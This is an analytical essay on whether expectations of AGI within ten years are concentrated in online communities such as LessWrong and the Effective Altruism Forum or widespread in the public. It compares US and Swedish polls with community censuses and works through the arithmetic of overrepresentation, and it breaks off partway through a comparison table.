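# Is belief in short AI timelines confined to a few online communities or spread across society?

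## What the question asks and how concentration can be measured

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A timeline is a person's estimate of when either one will arrive, usually the year by which they think it is as likely as not to exist. Some people put that year within the next decade. They are easy to find on a handful of websites that have discussed the subject since about 2009, but people disagree about whether they are common elsewhere.

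Forecasts can shift by decades depending on how a milestone is worded, so a count of people who expect "AGI soon" means little unless we know what they meant by it. In an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of AI that could do any task a human can do by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% for AI that could do any occupation until 2116, 69 years later. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of...* (2025) notes that the first milestone would seem to imply the second.

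Someone has a short timeline if they think there is at least a 50% chance of AGI or superintelligence within ten years of the date they are asked. A person who has expected AGI in 2030 since 2016 did not have a short timeline then, but has one in 2026. The 50% threshold is fairly high, so it excludes someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, even if they spend their career preparing for it.

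### The online communities

LessWrong is a forum about reasoning, decision-making and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, launched it in February 2009 as an offshoot of the group blog Overcoming Bias. It is the main hub of what its members call the rationalist community, people who try to think more clearly using probability theory and the psychology of bias. The community's other centre is Astral Codex Ten, a blog that a San Francisco Bay Area psychiatrist writes under the pen name Scott Alexander. It began in 2013 as Slate Star Codex and was renamed in 2021. Much of it is about medicine, philosophy and politics, so people may read it without being interested in AI.

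Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It began largely by comparing charities, and AI has since become one of its main causes. The Effective Altruism Forum opened in September 2014. The AI safety circles around all these sites are made up of researchers, policy staff and funders who work to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Many of them publish on LessWrong or its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum.

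These online communities have no membership lists, and the available counts vary widely. LessWrong had about 4.2 million unique visitors in 2025, who viewed about five pages each on average. Far fewer people feel attached enough to fill in a community survey. *2022 Survey Results* shows a peak of 3,083 respondents in 2016 and only 186 in 2022. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 respondents among readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. The blog was gaining about 20,000 unpaid subscribers a year, according to *Subscrive Drive 2024 + Free Unlocked Posts* (2024).

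Effective altruism has the best records, because the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the Forum and the movement's conferences, tracks who takes part. Li (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, reported these figures:

- The movement's newsletter had nearly 64,000 subscribers, of whom 14,535 clicked on at least one link during 2025.
- 11,419 people logged in to the Forum that year.
- 1,798 people read at least twenty Forum posts and also wrote something.
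- About 10,000 people engaged with the centre's programmes in more than a one-off way.

An older estimate was similar. The research group Rethink Priorities had survey answers from 926 highly engaged effective altruists and judged that it had reached about 40% of all such people, so it estimated there were 2,315. It estimated that 6,500 people were active in the movement overall, with a 90% interval from 4,700 to 10,000, as a commenter reported in the thread *What is the size of the EA community?* in 2020.

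These numbers cannot be added together because some people are counted in several of them. Almost half of the LessWrong respondents in 2022 had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey. A poll of the whole population does not help much either. When Rethink Priorities surveyed about 6,000 Americans, roughly 150 plausibly knew what effective altruism was, and at most one to three seemed really engaged with it. Scaled up to the adult population, that is roughly 40,000 to 130,000 people, but the estimate depends on one or two respondents. "The community" can mean a few thousand committed people, a much larger regular readership that nobody has counted, or millions who once followed a link.

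### Two positions

Effective altruists have argued for years about whether anyone else shares their expectations. In the early 2020s, a Forum commenter who studied computer science and worked in data science said they had never met anyone outside the movement who seriously believed that superintelligent systems could take over the world within decades. Everyone they knew in the field expected progress as usual. Another participant agreed, except about the companies trying to build AGI. If hardly anyone outside the movement seriously believed this could happen within decades, presumably even fewer believed it could happen within ten years.

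A sharper version appeared in late 2025. On the account in *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of...*, effective altruists who expect AGI soon have trusted a minority of experts over the majority, and bloggers and forum posters over people with a record in AI or forecasting. The post offers a mechanism too. A guess that AGI will arrive shockingly soon makes a better story than a guess of some year in the 2100s, so people repeat it more, and anyone who relies on the guesses they happen to hear gets a skewed sample. (The post's own guess is a chance well under 0.1% before 2033.)

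Defenders of the opposite view cite prominent people. The data scientist's critics listed Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates, the author Sam Harris and the signatories of a 2015 open letter on AI. In a later exchange, also in late 2025, another commenter named the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and added that even well-known sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus tend to guess ten or twenty years. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (2025) argues at length against the idea of imminent AGI, but acknowledges that Hinton gave a low-confidence range of five to twenty years in 2023 and repeated it in each of the next two years.

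Both sides' evidence proved fairly weak when checked. The open letter gave no dates. Gates had said that his timeline was at least five times as long as that of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist known for early dates, and the person who had put Gates on the list conceded that worrying about AI is different from expecting it soon. Hinton's estimate ranges from less than ten years to more than ten. The data scientist also conceded that personal acquaintances were a poor sample and that the timelines of AI researchers as a group could fairly be described as short to medium.

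It can also be hard to say who counts as an outsider. One participant cited the $124 million that investors had put into the AI company Anthropic, when it had few staff and no public product, as a sign that people with money at stake expected great things. Another replied that most of the money came from people close to effective altruism, among them Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Company staff are hard to classify too, because some read LessWrong and some do not, so the result of a count depends on whether it treats them all as insiders or outsiders.

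A list of names can refute the claim that nobody outside these communities believes in short timelines, but it can't show how many people outside them do. There could be ten famous outsiders who believe in short timelines whether the communities contain nearly all the believers or almost none.

### Three questions and some arithmetic

The dispute mixes up three questions:

1. What share of the community holds the belief?
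2. What share of all the people who hold the belief belong to the community?
3. Did the belief spread from the community to everyone else?

The first two have simple formulas:

Share of the community that believes = believers in the community ÷ members of the community

Community's share of believers = believers in the community ÷ (believers in the community + believers outside it)

A third quantity, the overrepresentation ratio, compares the two populations:

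Overrepresentation ratio = share of the community that believes ÷ share of everyone else that believes

These measures can differ widely, so a high value of one does not imply a high value of another. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the community has 200,000 members in a country about the size of the United States, with 260 million other adults. Under a loose definition of belief, 60% of members and 20% of everyone else believe. Under a strict definition, 30% of members and 0.05% of everyone else do.

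| Invented figures | Loose definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the community that believes | 60% | 30% |
| Believers in the community | 120,000 | 60,000 |
| Share of everyone else that believes | 20% | 0.05% |
| Believers outside the community | 52 million | 130,000 |
| Overrepresentation ratio | 3 | 600 |
| Community's share of believers | 0.2% | 32% |

Under the loose definition, members are three times as likely to believe as outsiders, and a visitor to the community would meet believers everywhere. Yet 998 out of every 1,000 believers are outside it. Under the strict definition, half as many members count as believers, but the community's share of all believers rises more than a hundredfold, to about a third. Both sides of the Forum dispute could therefore be describing this same country correctly. The data scientist asked who "seriously believes", which is a strict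 test, while a poll that asks people to pick a date is a loose one.

The reason for the gap is that outsiders are so numerous. A little rearrangement of the formulas gives:

Believers inside ÷ believers outside = overrepresentation ratio × (members ÷ non-members)

In the example there is one member for every 1,300 non-members, so the community contains half of all believers only if its members are 1,300 times as likely to believe as non-members. If 60% of members believe, the share of non-members who believe would have to be about 0.05%. Once more than one non-member in 1,300 (about 0.08%) believes, the community cannot contain most of the believers, even if every member believes.

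The result also depends on who counts as a member. If the community is 10,000 committed people instead of 200,000 readers, and the strict percentages stay the same, the share of all believers who belong to it drops from about a third to about 2%. A real calculation would also have to leave out members who live in other countries, since these communities are international and most polls are national.

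The strict column is the hardest to measure with polls. If 0.05% of outsiders hold a firm belief, a survey of 2,000 of them will find one such person on average. If another 1% tick the same box carelessly or make up an answer on the spot, the survey will find about twenty more, and a pollster who took the answers at face value would report some 2.7 million firm believers where there are 130,000. Ordinary polls can distinguish 20% from 2%, but they are close to useless for distinguishing 0.05% from 0.5%, and that difference determines whether the community accounts for about a third of the firm believers or about 4%.

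This arithmetic cannot answer the third question, whether the belief spread from the community. An idea can start on a small forum and reach millions of people through books and newspapers, so that the forum's members become a tiny fraction of the believers. A community can also be full of believers it did not persuade. *Thoughts on short timelines* makes this point about effective altruists who are regarded as experts on AI: someone who thinks AGI is likely to come soon is much more likely to spend years thinking and talking about it, so the group selects for the belief. Or insiders and outsiders may have watched the same AI products improve and separately drawn the same conclusion. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing when people came to the belief and whom they heard it from, which a single survey of who believes what does not record.

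### How much belief counts as belief

"Loose" and "strict" stand for a real difference in what people do with the idea, and it helps to separate three levels.

The weakest form of belief is giving a date when asked. A respondent reads a question about when AI will match humans and picks an option, having thought about it for years or only for a few seconds.

Holding a settled view requires more. The person must have held the opinion before the interview, be likely to give roughly the same answer next month or to a differently worded question, and recognise its implications, such as that a child now starting school might never enter a normal job market. The view need not rest on the person's own reasoning. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* criticises members who feel they know nothing about AI and trust that the community is probably right. This is deference,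 which means adopting a belief because trusted people hold it. Members who defer may be sincere and should count as believers. But if a thousand members all defer to the same five people, they have not made a thousand separate judgments, and a survey of the community cannot easily show whether this has happened.

Belief can also be measured by whether people act on it, by changing jobs, moving savings, giving money or putting off a degree. This seems the most demanding test because it requires some sacrifice, but some people act without holding a settled view. In the replies to that same post, one commenter argued that a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade is enough to justify what effective altruists spend on it. By that reasoning, a person can devote a working life to AI safety while thinking there is a 90% chance that transformative AI won't arrive in the next ten years.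 Many people who do hold a settled view don't act on it, perhaps because they see nothing useful to do.

A person's job and public arguments can be poor evidence of their beliefs about AI timelines. One participant in the late-2025 debates defended taking near-term AGI seriously and worked on AI-related forecasting, so a researcher who counted believers by occupation or public argument would have included them. But they strongly agreed that AGI would probably not arrive within ten years, said they did AI work because people would pay more for it, and donated their own money to animal welfare.

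## Surveys of the general public

Pollsters often ask people how they feel about AI, but few have asked when they expect AGI, and the answers vary widely. In autumn 2025, about half of American adults expected superhuman AI within five years. A year earlier, only 13% of Swedes expected machines that could do every job within ten years. All of these surveys measure the weakest form of belief, which is giving a date when asked.

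### The first American surveys

In 2018, researchers at the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults (Zhang and Dafoe 2019, *High-level machine intelligence*). They asked for the probability that in ten, twenty and fifty years there would be machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human does today, including answering the kind of common-sense questions that travel agents get. They told respondents to ignore work that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service.

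The median answer was a 54% chance by 2028, so at least half of the sample had a short timeline. Outright scepticism was rare, and three quarters of respondents put the chance at 30% or higher. The median rose to 70% for 2038 and 88% for 2068.

To compare the public with AI researchers, Zhang and Dafoe fitted a smooth curve to each person's three probabilities, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year was 2026 for the public and 2061 for the AI researchers whom Katja Grace and colleagues had surveyed in 2016.

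The researchers were forecasting a harder milestone, because their definition required machines to beat all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe thought the 35-year gap was too large for this difference to explain. They also cited a pilot survey from July 2017 in which American workers on the website Mechanical Turk gave a median 44% chance of human-level AI by 2027. Neither argument is very strong. The pilot asked about computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is also an easier milestone than the researchers' one. And a change of wording can shift forecasts by more than 35 years, as it did in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

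The computer scientist Toby Walsh found a smaller gap at about the same time. According to Zhang and Dafoe, his median expert also gave 2061, while his median non-expert gave 2039. The non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, so they may have been more interested in the subject than most people. Even so, the typical reader did not have a short timeline, since 2039 was more than twenty years away.

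The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to possible digital minds, got much earlier dates in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI widely known. In its representative survey of American adults, called AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience), the median respondent expected AGI in two years and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five.

The institute did not define the terms, because it wanted to learn how people understood them on their own. The answers suggest that many respondents were guessing. AGI and human-level AI mean nearly the same thing to most people who use both terms, but respondents put them three years apart, and they expected superintelligence no later than human-level AI. The institute's summary is also unclear about how it counted people who answered "never" or had no idea. Leaving them out could make a median much earlier.

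### People who think it has already happened

Some survey respondents who are counted as expecting AGI soon think it is already here. The polling company Public First asked Americans when an AI as smart as a human, "either a computer program or a robot", was likely to be first developed. In May 2024, 55% expected it by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier, according to *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024). But 28% thought it had already happened. If the 55% includes them, as it seems to, only about 27% expected it to arrive in the next fifteen years or so, and the share expecting it to arrive within ten years must have been even smaller.

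The 28% is hard to interpret. These respondents may have been impressed by a chatbot, or they may have used "smart" loosely. The public had no common standard for human-level intelligence, and over 40% thought an AI would need to feel emotions to be as smart as a human. Only 32% were confident that they could explain how modern AI models worked, and 44% hadn't known that leading laboratories were trying to build superintelligence. When Public First asked about AI at least ten times as intelligent as a human, around half expected it by the end of the 2040s.

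The most striking recent figures come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Its pollster, Bryson Gillette, questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted the sample to match the population. Respondents read descriptions of two technologies:

- Expert-level AI works on its own and performs as well as skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks. The examples included conducting original research, diagnosing patients, managing corporate strategy and learning entirely new skills.
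- Superhuman AI significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 49% of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. These terms are close to the usual meanings of AGI and superintelligence. The share with short timelines would be higher if it included everyone who chose six to ten years.

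Respondents could also answer "already exists", and the institute does not say whether its 49% includes them. The survey's descriptions of the technologies may also have influenced answers. They named large companies working on each one, and the description of superhuman AI added that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI "within months or even weeks". Even so, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that few respondents thought expert-level AI would lead quickly to superhuman AI. The institute, which commissioned the poll, says the public expects superhuman AI only "slightly" later than expert-level AI, while Bryson Gillette, the pollster, summarises the same answers as a "much longer" timeline.

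### Why Swedes gave later dates

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to answer a survey online or on paper between June and October 2024. About a quarter (1,026) did. The survey asked whether AI would eventually produce machines able to do "all types of jobs" as well as people do, and 28.4% thought it would. Those who said yes then picked a date. The survey asked about other possible effects of AI in the same way.

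| Share of Swedes expecting each development | Within 5 years | In 6–10 years | In 11–20 years | In more than 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that do all jobs as well as humans | 4.8% | 8.3% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligent machines that humans cannot control | 3.1% | 6.4% | 13.7% | 10.8% | 66.1% |
| Very large increase in unemployment | 9.0% | 18.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 59.1% |
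| Major medical breakthroughs | 22.1% | 35.2% | 21.2% | 4.1% | 17.4% |

Adding the first two columns shows that 13.1% of respondents expected that machines could do all jobs within ten years (the paper's discussion gives 12%), and 9.5% expected uncontrollable superintelligence by then. The 9.5% excludes anyone who expected superintelligence but thought people could control it.

In the first row, the median is eleven to fifteen years among people who gave a date, but "never" if the calculation includes people who said "never". A pollster who publishes only a median, as the Sentience Institute did, could therefore report either result from the same answers.

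Swedes may not be so much more sceptical than Americans. A person could expect AI to surpass every scientist and still doubt that it could do "all types of jobs", which include plumbing and nursing. As Fors Connolly and colleagues point out, AI researchers also give much later dates for automating every occupation than for automating every task. This might explain why more Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than machines that could do every job (28%).

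The answer options were also laid out differently. Swedes first had to say whether the development would ever happen, so the 72% who said no never had to choose a date. Bryson Gillette gave Americans a single list of eight answers, including five future dates and only one "never". The surveys also differed in year and in how they reached people, so it's impossible to tell from these results how much each difference contributed.

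In the earlier example, the online community could contain most of the believers only if fewer than about 0.08% of outsiders believed. Even in Sweden, 13% gave a date within ten years, more than 150 times that share. If picking a date that soon is enough to count as believing, nearly all believers are outside the online communities.

### What Americans expect AI to do in ten years

From 31 March to 2 April 2026, YouGov asked 1,099 American adults how capable AI was at various tasks compared with people who do them professionally, and how capable it would be "a decade from now". The poll avoided the word AGI. Each respondent saw a random 15 of the 22 tasks. The table adds together everyone in YouGov (2026) who thought AI was, or would be, at least about equal to the professionals.

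| Share who think AI at least equals professionals | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% |
| Creating software | 54% | 55% |
| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 47% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 49% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% |
| Running a business | 29% | 33% |
| Writing legislation | 28% | 36% |
| Conducting therapy | 24% | 28% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 22% | 25% |

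Judging by these answers, Americans expect AI to be only slightly better in 2036 than in 2026. Driving had the largest increase of the 22 tasks, at twelve percentage points. Most respondents expected AI to match professionals within a decade at only five tasks: translation, software, weather prediction, content recommendation and stock-market prediction.

A person who expects AGI by 2036 should expect AI to match professionals at most of the tasks on the list. Only 25% of respondents expected this for ethical decisions, so at most about a quarter could have expected it for every task. Requiring every task is too strict, because the list included good stand-up comedy, which few definitions of AGI require. But running a business is ordinary intellectual work, and only a third expected AI to do that as well as professionals.

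These results are very hard to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's. In its survey, 49% expected that within two years a system would be able to do original research, diagnose patients, manage a company's strategy and more. Six months later, YouGov also found 49%, but for diagnosis alone and within ten years. Many people probably accept an early date for a technology that a pollster describes to them, but don't think of that technology when asked about doctors or managers. This seems more likely than Americans becoming so much more sceptical in half a year. People who firmly expected AGI by 2030 should have given similar answers in both polls.

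### Questions without a date

Many other polls ask whether AI will ever surpass humans. In a March 2025 poll of 1,132 Americans, 13% said AI was already more intelligent than people, and another 47% thought it very or somewhat likely that it eventually would be (YouGov, 2025). About a quarter thought it unlikely, and 17% were not sure.

YouGov also regularly asks people which statement about robots they most agree with. One option is that most robots have already developed higher intelligence than humans, according to Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future*. In the British version in October 2023, 50% thought robots would be able to develop higher intelligence in the future, 19% thought they would not, and 18% did not know, TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023) reported.

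Someone who expects this in 2200 can agree with all of these statements, so agreement doesn't show how many people have short timelines. In the Swedish survey, fewer than half of those who expected machines to do every job expected it within ten years. If the British were similar, the 50% would shrink to less than 25%, but it is not certain that they are.

Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) brings together surveys from more than 30 countries and finds people in Southeast Asia the most optimistic about AI, with North Americans and Europeans more sceptical. But people can be optimistic about AI whatever timeline they expect. A person in Indonesia may be hopeful because they expect useful translation software and better medical care, without having any view on AGI. All the answers above that give dates come from the United States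 and Sweden, and there is little reason to assume that people in China or India would give the same ones.

### Are the believers a distinct group?

The surveys show only weak signs that people who believe in short timelines are unusually young, educated or knowledgeable about computers, and some differences are in the opposite direction. We might expect believers to have these traits if short timelines had spread to the public mainly from technical forums.

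In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the 195 people with a degree in computer science or engineering were a little more cautious about timelines than other respondents. They gave a median 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028 and 73% by 2068, compared with 54% and 88% among everyone else. Half of these graduates still had short timelines, giving at least a 50% chance by 2028.

Bryson Gillette published breakdowns of whether people thought advanced AI would ever be developed, but not of when they expected it. It also quizzed respondents on what AI can already do and grouped them by score.

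| Share who think the technology will be developed | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 75% | 67% |
| Aged 18–54 | 72% | 64% |
| Aged 55 and over | 79% | 70% |
| No college degree | 72% | 65% |
| College degree | 80% | 70% |
| Low quiz score | 59% | 54% |
| High quiz score | 86% | 77% |
| Rate their own AI knowledge as basic | 76% | 70% |
| Rate their own AI knowledge as advanced or expert | 71% | 59% |

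Older people were more likely than younger people to expect both technologies, and men and women differed by only two points. Education made a modest difference and knowledge a large one, but the direction of the difference depended on how Bryson Gillette measured knowledge. People who did well on the quiz were much more likely to expect superhuman AI, while people who called themselves advanced or expert were less likely to expect it than people who claimed only a basic understanding. More than a third of the self-described experts thought something would prevent it.

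The quiz result may partly reflect the choice of questions. For some questions, the right answer was that AI "already can" do something, such as deceive humans. People who think highly of AI's abilities would get those questions right more often, and they would presumably also be more likely to expect superhuman AI. They would do worse on other questions, where the right answer was that AI could not yet do something, such as run a successful company.

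The best evidence on whether people's backgrounds are linked to the dates they expect comes from Sweden. Among people who expected machines to do every job, Fors Connolly and colleagues found no significant link between the expected date and education, gender, age or self-rated knowledge of AI. They found two weak links for uncontrollable superintelligence: older people expected it sooner, and people who rated their knowledge highly expected it later. The second is the opposite of what we'd expect if learning about AI generally convinced people that superintelligence was near.

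The Swedish researchers also used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. They used five of the six questions, leaving out the one about machines doing every job.

- Optimists (47%) expected medical breakthroughs and often better living standards. Only 11% of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence.
- Ambivalent people (42%) mostly expected medical breakthroughs too, but 70% also expected mass unemployment, 69% expected serious damage to democracy and 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence.
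- Sceptics (11%) expected little of anything. A third of them expected medical breakthroughs and none expected better living standards.

Multiplying the group sizes by these percentages suggests that roughly four in five of the Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence were in the ambivalent group. Compared with the optimists, this group was less likely to have had higher education and more likely to be male. Their belief in superintelligence seems to be part of a wider expectation that AI will go badly, including through lost jobs and a weaker democracy. This differs from studying AI progress and concluding that superintelligence is likely by a particular year.

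Americans' expectations about whether AI could do their own jobs vary little with income or education. Public First asked Americans to rate from 0 to 10 how likely it was that an AI could do their job as well as they could within twenty years. The average was 4.7, and people with a bachelor's or master's degree gave slightly higher ratings than people who had only finished high school.

Using AI may affect how people judge current systems. In July 2026 YouGov asked Americans to compare AI's thinking ability with that of various public figures and with their own. Of the 14 people compared, including the respondents themselves, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one whom more respondents rated above AI than below it. Heavy users of AI rated it higher than others did. This does not show that they expect AGI sooner, because a person can be impressed by today's AI and think that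 progress is about to slow down.

These breakdowns cover everyone who picked an answer, including people who had never thought about the subject. A tiny group of firm believers who all had technical jobs and read the same websites would not visibly change any row in the tables.

### Being worried about AI is different from expecting AGI soon

By autumn 2026 most Americans were worried about AI. In September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) described a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre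 NORC in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

None of these answers includes a year, so they don't show that the public agrees with the online communities about timelines. How concerned people are depends on how bad they think an outcome would be, as well as how likely and how soon. Someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away can reasonably be very concerned if they see a 5% chance of human extinction within their grandchildren's lifetime. A person who expects AGI by 2030 may look forward to it and tell a pollster that they are not concerned at all.

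Much of the worry is about things that do not require AGI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. In a March 2025 YouGov poll, 85% were at least somewhat concerned about misleading fake video and audio, while 37% were concerned that AI would end the human race.

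A person may say AI is developing "too fast" because lawmakers cannot regulate it or workers cannot retrain quickly enough, without having any opinion about where it will end up or when. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 30% of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Respondents could have chosen either answer because of what AI was already doing.

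People can worry about AI while expecting little progress. In YouGov's poll from spring 2026, respondents as a group expected AI to be only slightly more capable in ten years. Yet 64% thought advances in AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, and almost half said they were concerned.

Levels of concern also vary between pollsters, even when the questions are almost identical. In 2023 the Sentience Institute found that 52% of Americans were concerned about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov used nearly the same words two years later and got 37%. The difference may come from the pollsters' samples or answer options rather than a change in opinion. When one organisation repeats its own question, results can be much steadier. In June 2026, 52% of American adults felt more concerned than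 excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

Asking people what AI will be able to do comes closer to asking about timelines than asking whether they are worried does. On 21 November 2026, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans whether AI would be able to solve mathematical problems that the best human mathematicians can't. But the question gave no date and covered only one field, and Americans' expectations differ by field. In the spring poll, 55% thought AI would at least match professionals at creating software within ten years, but only 26% expected this for judging court cases.

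## Surveys inside the online communities

LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and groups close to them have run their own surveys about AI. In every survey that asked about AGI or something close to it, at least half of respondents had short timelines. The respondents were all volunteers, and they disagreed more than the medians suggest. The recent surveys were also small. Among those since 2022 that published both dates and a number of respondents, the largest had 558.

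### The LessWrong census

Volunteers have surveyed LessWrong's readers in most years since 2009. They regularly ask by what year the reader thinks the singularity will occur. The word has no agreed meaning but usually refers to a time when AI changes the world so fast that nobody can predict what comes next. Respondents generally expect it some years after AGI.

| LessWrong census | Responses | Usable singularity dates | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
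|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 186 | 132 | 2035 | 2043 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 558 | 391 | 2033 | 2040 | 2060 |
| 2024 | 279 | 193 | 2032 | 2040 | 2060 |

A quarter of respondents gave the first-quartile year or earlier, and a quarter gave the third-quartile year or later. The organiser excluded dates in the past and, in 2022 and 2024, some absurdly distant ones. In *2022 Survey Results*, the mean was the year 9476 before the organiser removed three answers.

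In 2022, fewer than a quarter of the people surveyed in these communities expected a singularity within ten years. About a quarter did in 2023, and between a quarter and a half did in 2024.

The 2023 census also asked when AI would be able to do the "intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do", a milestone closer to AGI. The median of the 425 answers was 2030, with quartiles of 2026 and 2035. Between half and three quarters of these people therefore had short timelines, although the typical respondent didn't expect a singularity until 2040.

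The wording doesn't say whether AI must do all such tasks or only some. Thirty-one people gave 2023 or an earlier year, apparently because they thought existing chatbots qualified, and the organiser conceded that they had a point. Their replies made up 7% of the answers, and leaving them out doesn't change the median. By comparison, 28% of the Americans polled by Public First in May 2024 thought that an AI as smart as a human already existed.

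Another 133 respondents left the question blank. Even if all of them thought AI would never reach that level, at least 38% of the whole sample gave 2030 or earlier. Blanks matter more for the singularity question, which about three in ten people skipped in 2023. The instructions on when to leave it blank have also changed over the years. Counting every blank as "never" could make the 2023 median up to twenty years later.

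### How the dates have moved

Respondents in earlier rounds gave much later dates. In all five censuses from 2011 to 2016, the third quartile for the singularity was 2150, so a quarter of the people who gave a date thought it was well over a century away. The median was later than 2060 in 2016. By 2022 it was 2043, earlier than the first quartile in 2016.

The median fell by more than 17 years between 2016 and 2022, and by only three years after that. It is impossible to tell when in those six years most of the fall happened, because the rounds in between were tiny or left no usable data.

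Some of the fall may come from a change in who answered. Far fewer people responded in 2022 than in 2016, and the share who had read nearly all of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, rose by about ten percentage points. The organiser suspected that fewer casual readers had found the survey. Only a quarter of the 2022 respondents said they had taken an earlier census, so most of them can't have changed their answers between rounds. But the 2023 census had three times as many respondents as the 2022 one and produced almost the same dates, which suggests that the 2022 result wasn't due to chance in a small sample. The organiser wasn't surprised by the direction of the change, given how much AI had improved.

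The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) was open until at least 7 January 2026, and the organiser planned to analyse the responses later that month. The 2024 medians may therefore be out of date.

### The Effective Altruism Forum poll

In late 2025 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum copied the two LessWrong questions into *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* (2025). Voters gave the year by which they thought each event had a 50% chance of happening. The median was 2035 for AI that could do experts' intellectual tasks, which *Quick Polls* treated as AGI, and 2038.5 for the singularity.

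The author compared these with LessWrong medians of 2030 for AGI and 2040 for the singularity. Both figures match the 2023 census, but respondents might have answered differently by 2025, when the comparison was made. So it is hard to be confident that effective altruists expect AGI five years later than LessWrong readers do.

Voters chose from 21 options: years from 2026 to 2300, "later" and "never". There was no option between 2032 and 2035, so anyone whose best guess was 2033 or 2034 had to round it. The author thought a continuous scale would have given a median of about 2034.

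At least half of the voters chose 2035 or earlier, which counts as a short timeline if "short" means within ten years. About 15% chose 2030 or earlier, so at least a third of all voters picked 2032 or 2035. If "short" meant within five years, the share of voters with short timelines would fall to about 15%.

### AI safety leaders and newsletter readers

The most carefully worded question went to a much smaller group, the attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. The Centre for Effective Altruism holds this meeting for leading people who work on existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future. Before the meeting, the organisers asked attendees when there would be a 50% chance of AGI, defined as one or more AI systems that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply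 than human workers. Automation only had to be feasible, so respondents could ignore how long employers would take to adopt it.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them. The median year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Of the 59, 22% thought AGI at least as likely as not by the end of 2030, and 73% thought so by the end of 2035. Forty-eight also gave the year by which they saw a 25% chance, and the median was 2030.

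Several respondents said they gave later dates because the definition included physical work. One would have subtracted one to three years if the question had covered only jobs done on a computer. If AGI were defined by intellectual work alone, the leaders' median might be nearer to 2031.

A group with less experience gave still earlier dates for a harder milestone. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest invited people, mainly through its monthly AI newsletter and posts on X, to forecast that year's AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed the 421 responses. Half of the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% by 2040. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Nearly three quarters of the forecasters said they had some professional or academic experience in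 AI, but most of those had five years or less.

The newsletter readers gave a median date three years earlier than the leaders did, even though they were asked about a harder milestone, doing every task rather than 90% of jobs. Who the organisers invited seems to have affected the answers more than the definition did. Epoch AI describes these forecasters as "probably more bullish on rapid near-term AI progress than almost anyone else".

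The next table compares the surveys using the same measure. For surveys that published only medians or quartiles, it shows a range or a minimum instead of an exact share.

| Survey | Milestone | Share expecting it within about ten years |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong census, 2023 | Experts' intellectual tasks | 50–75% |
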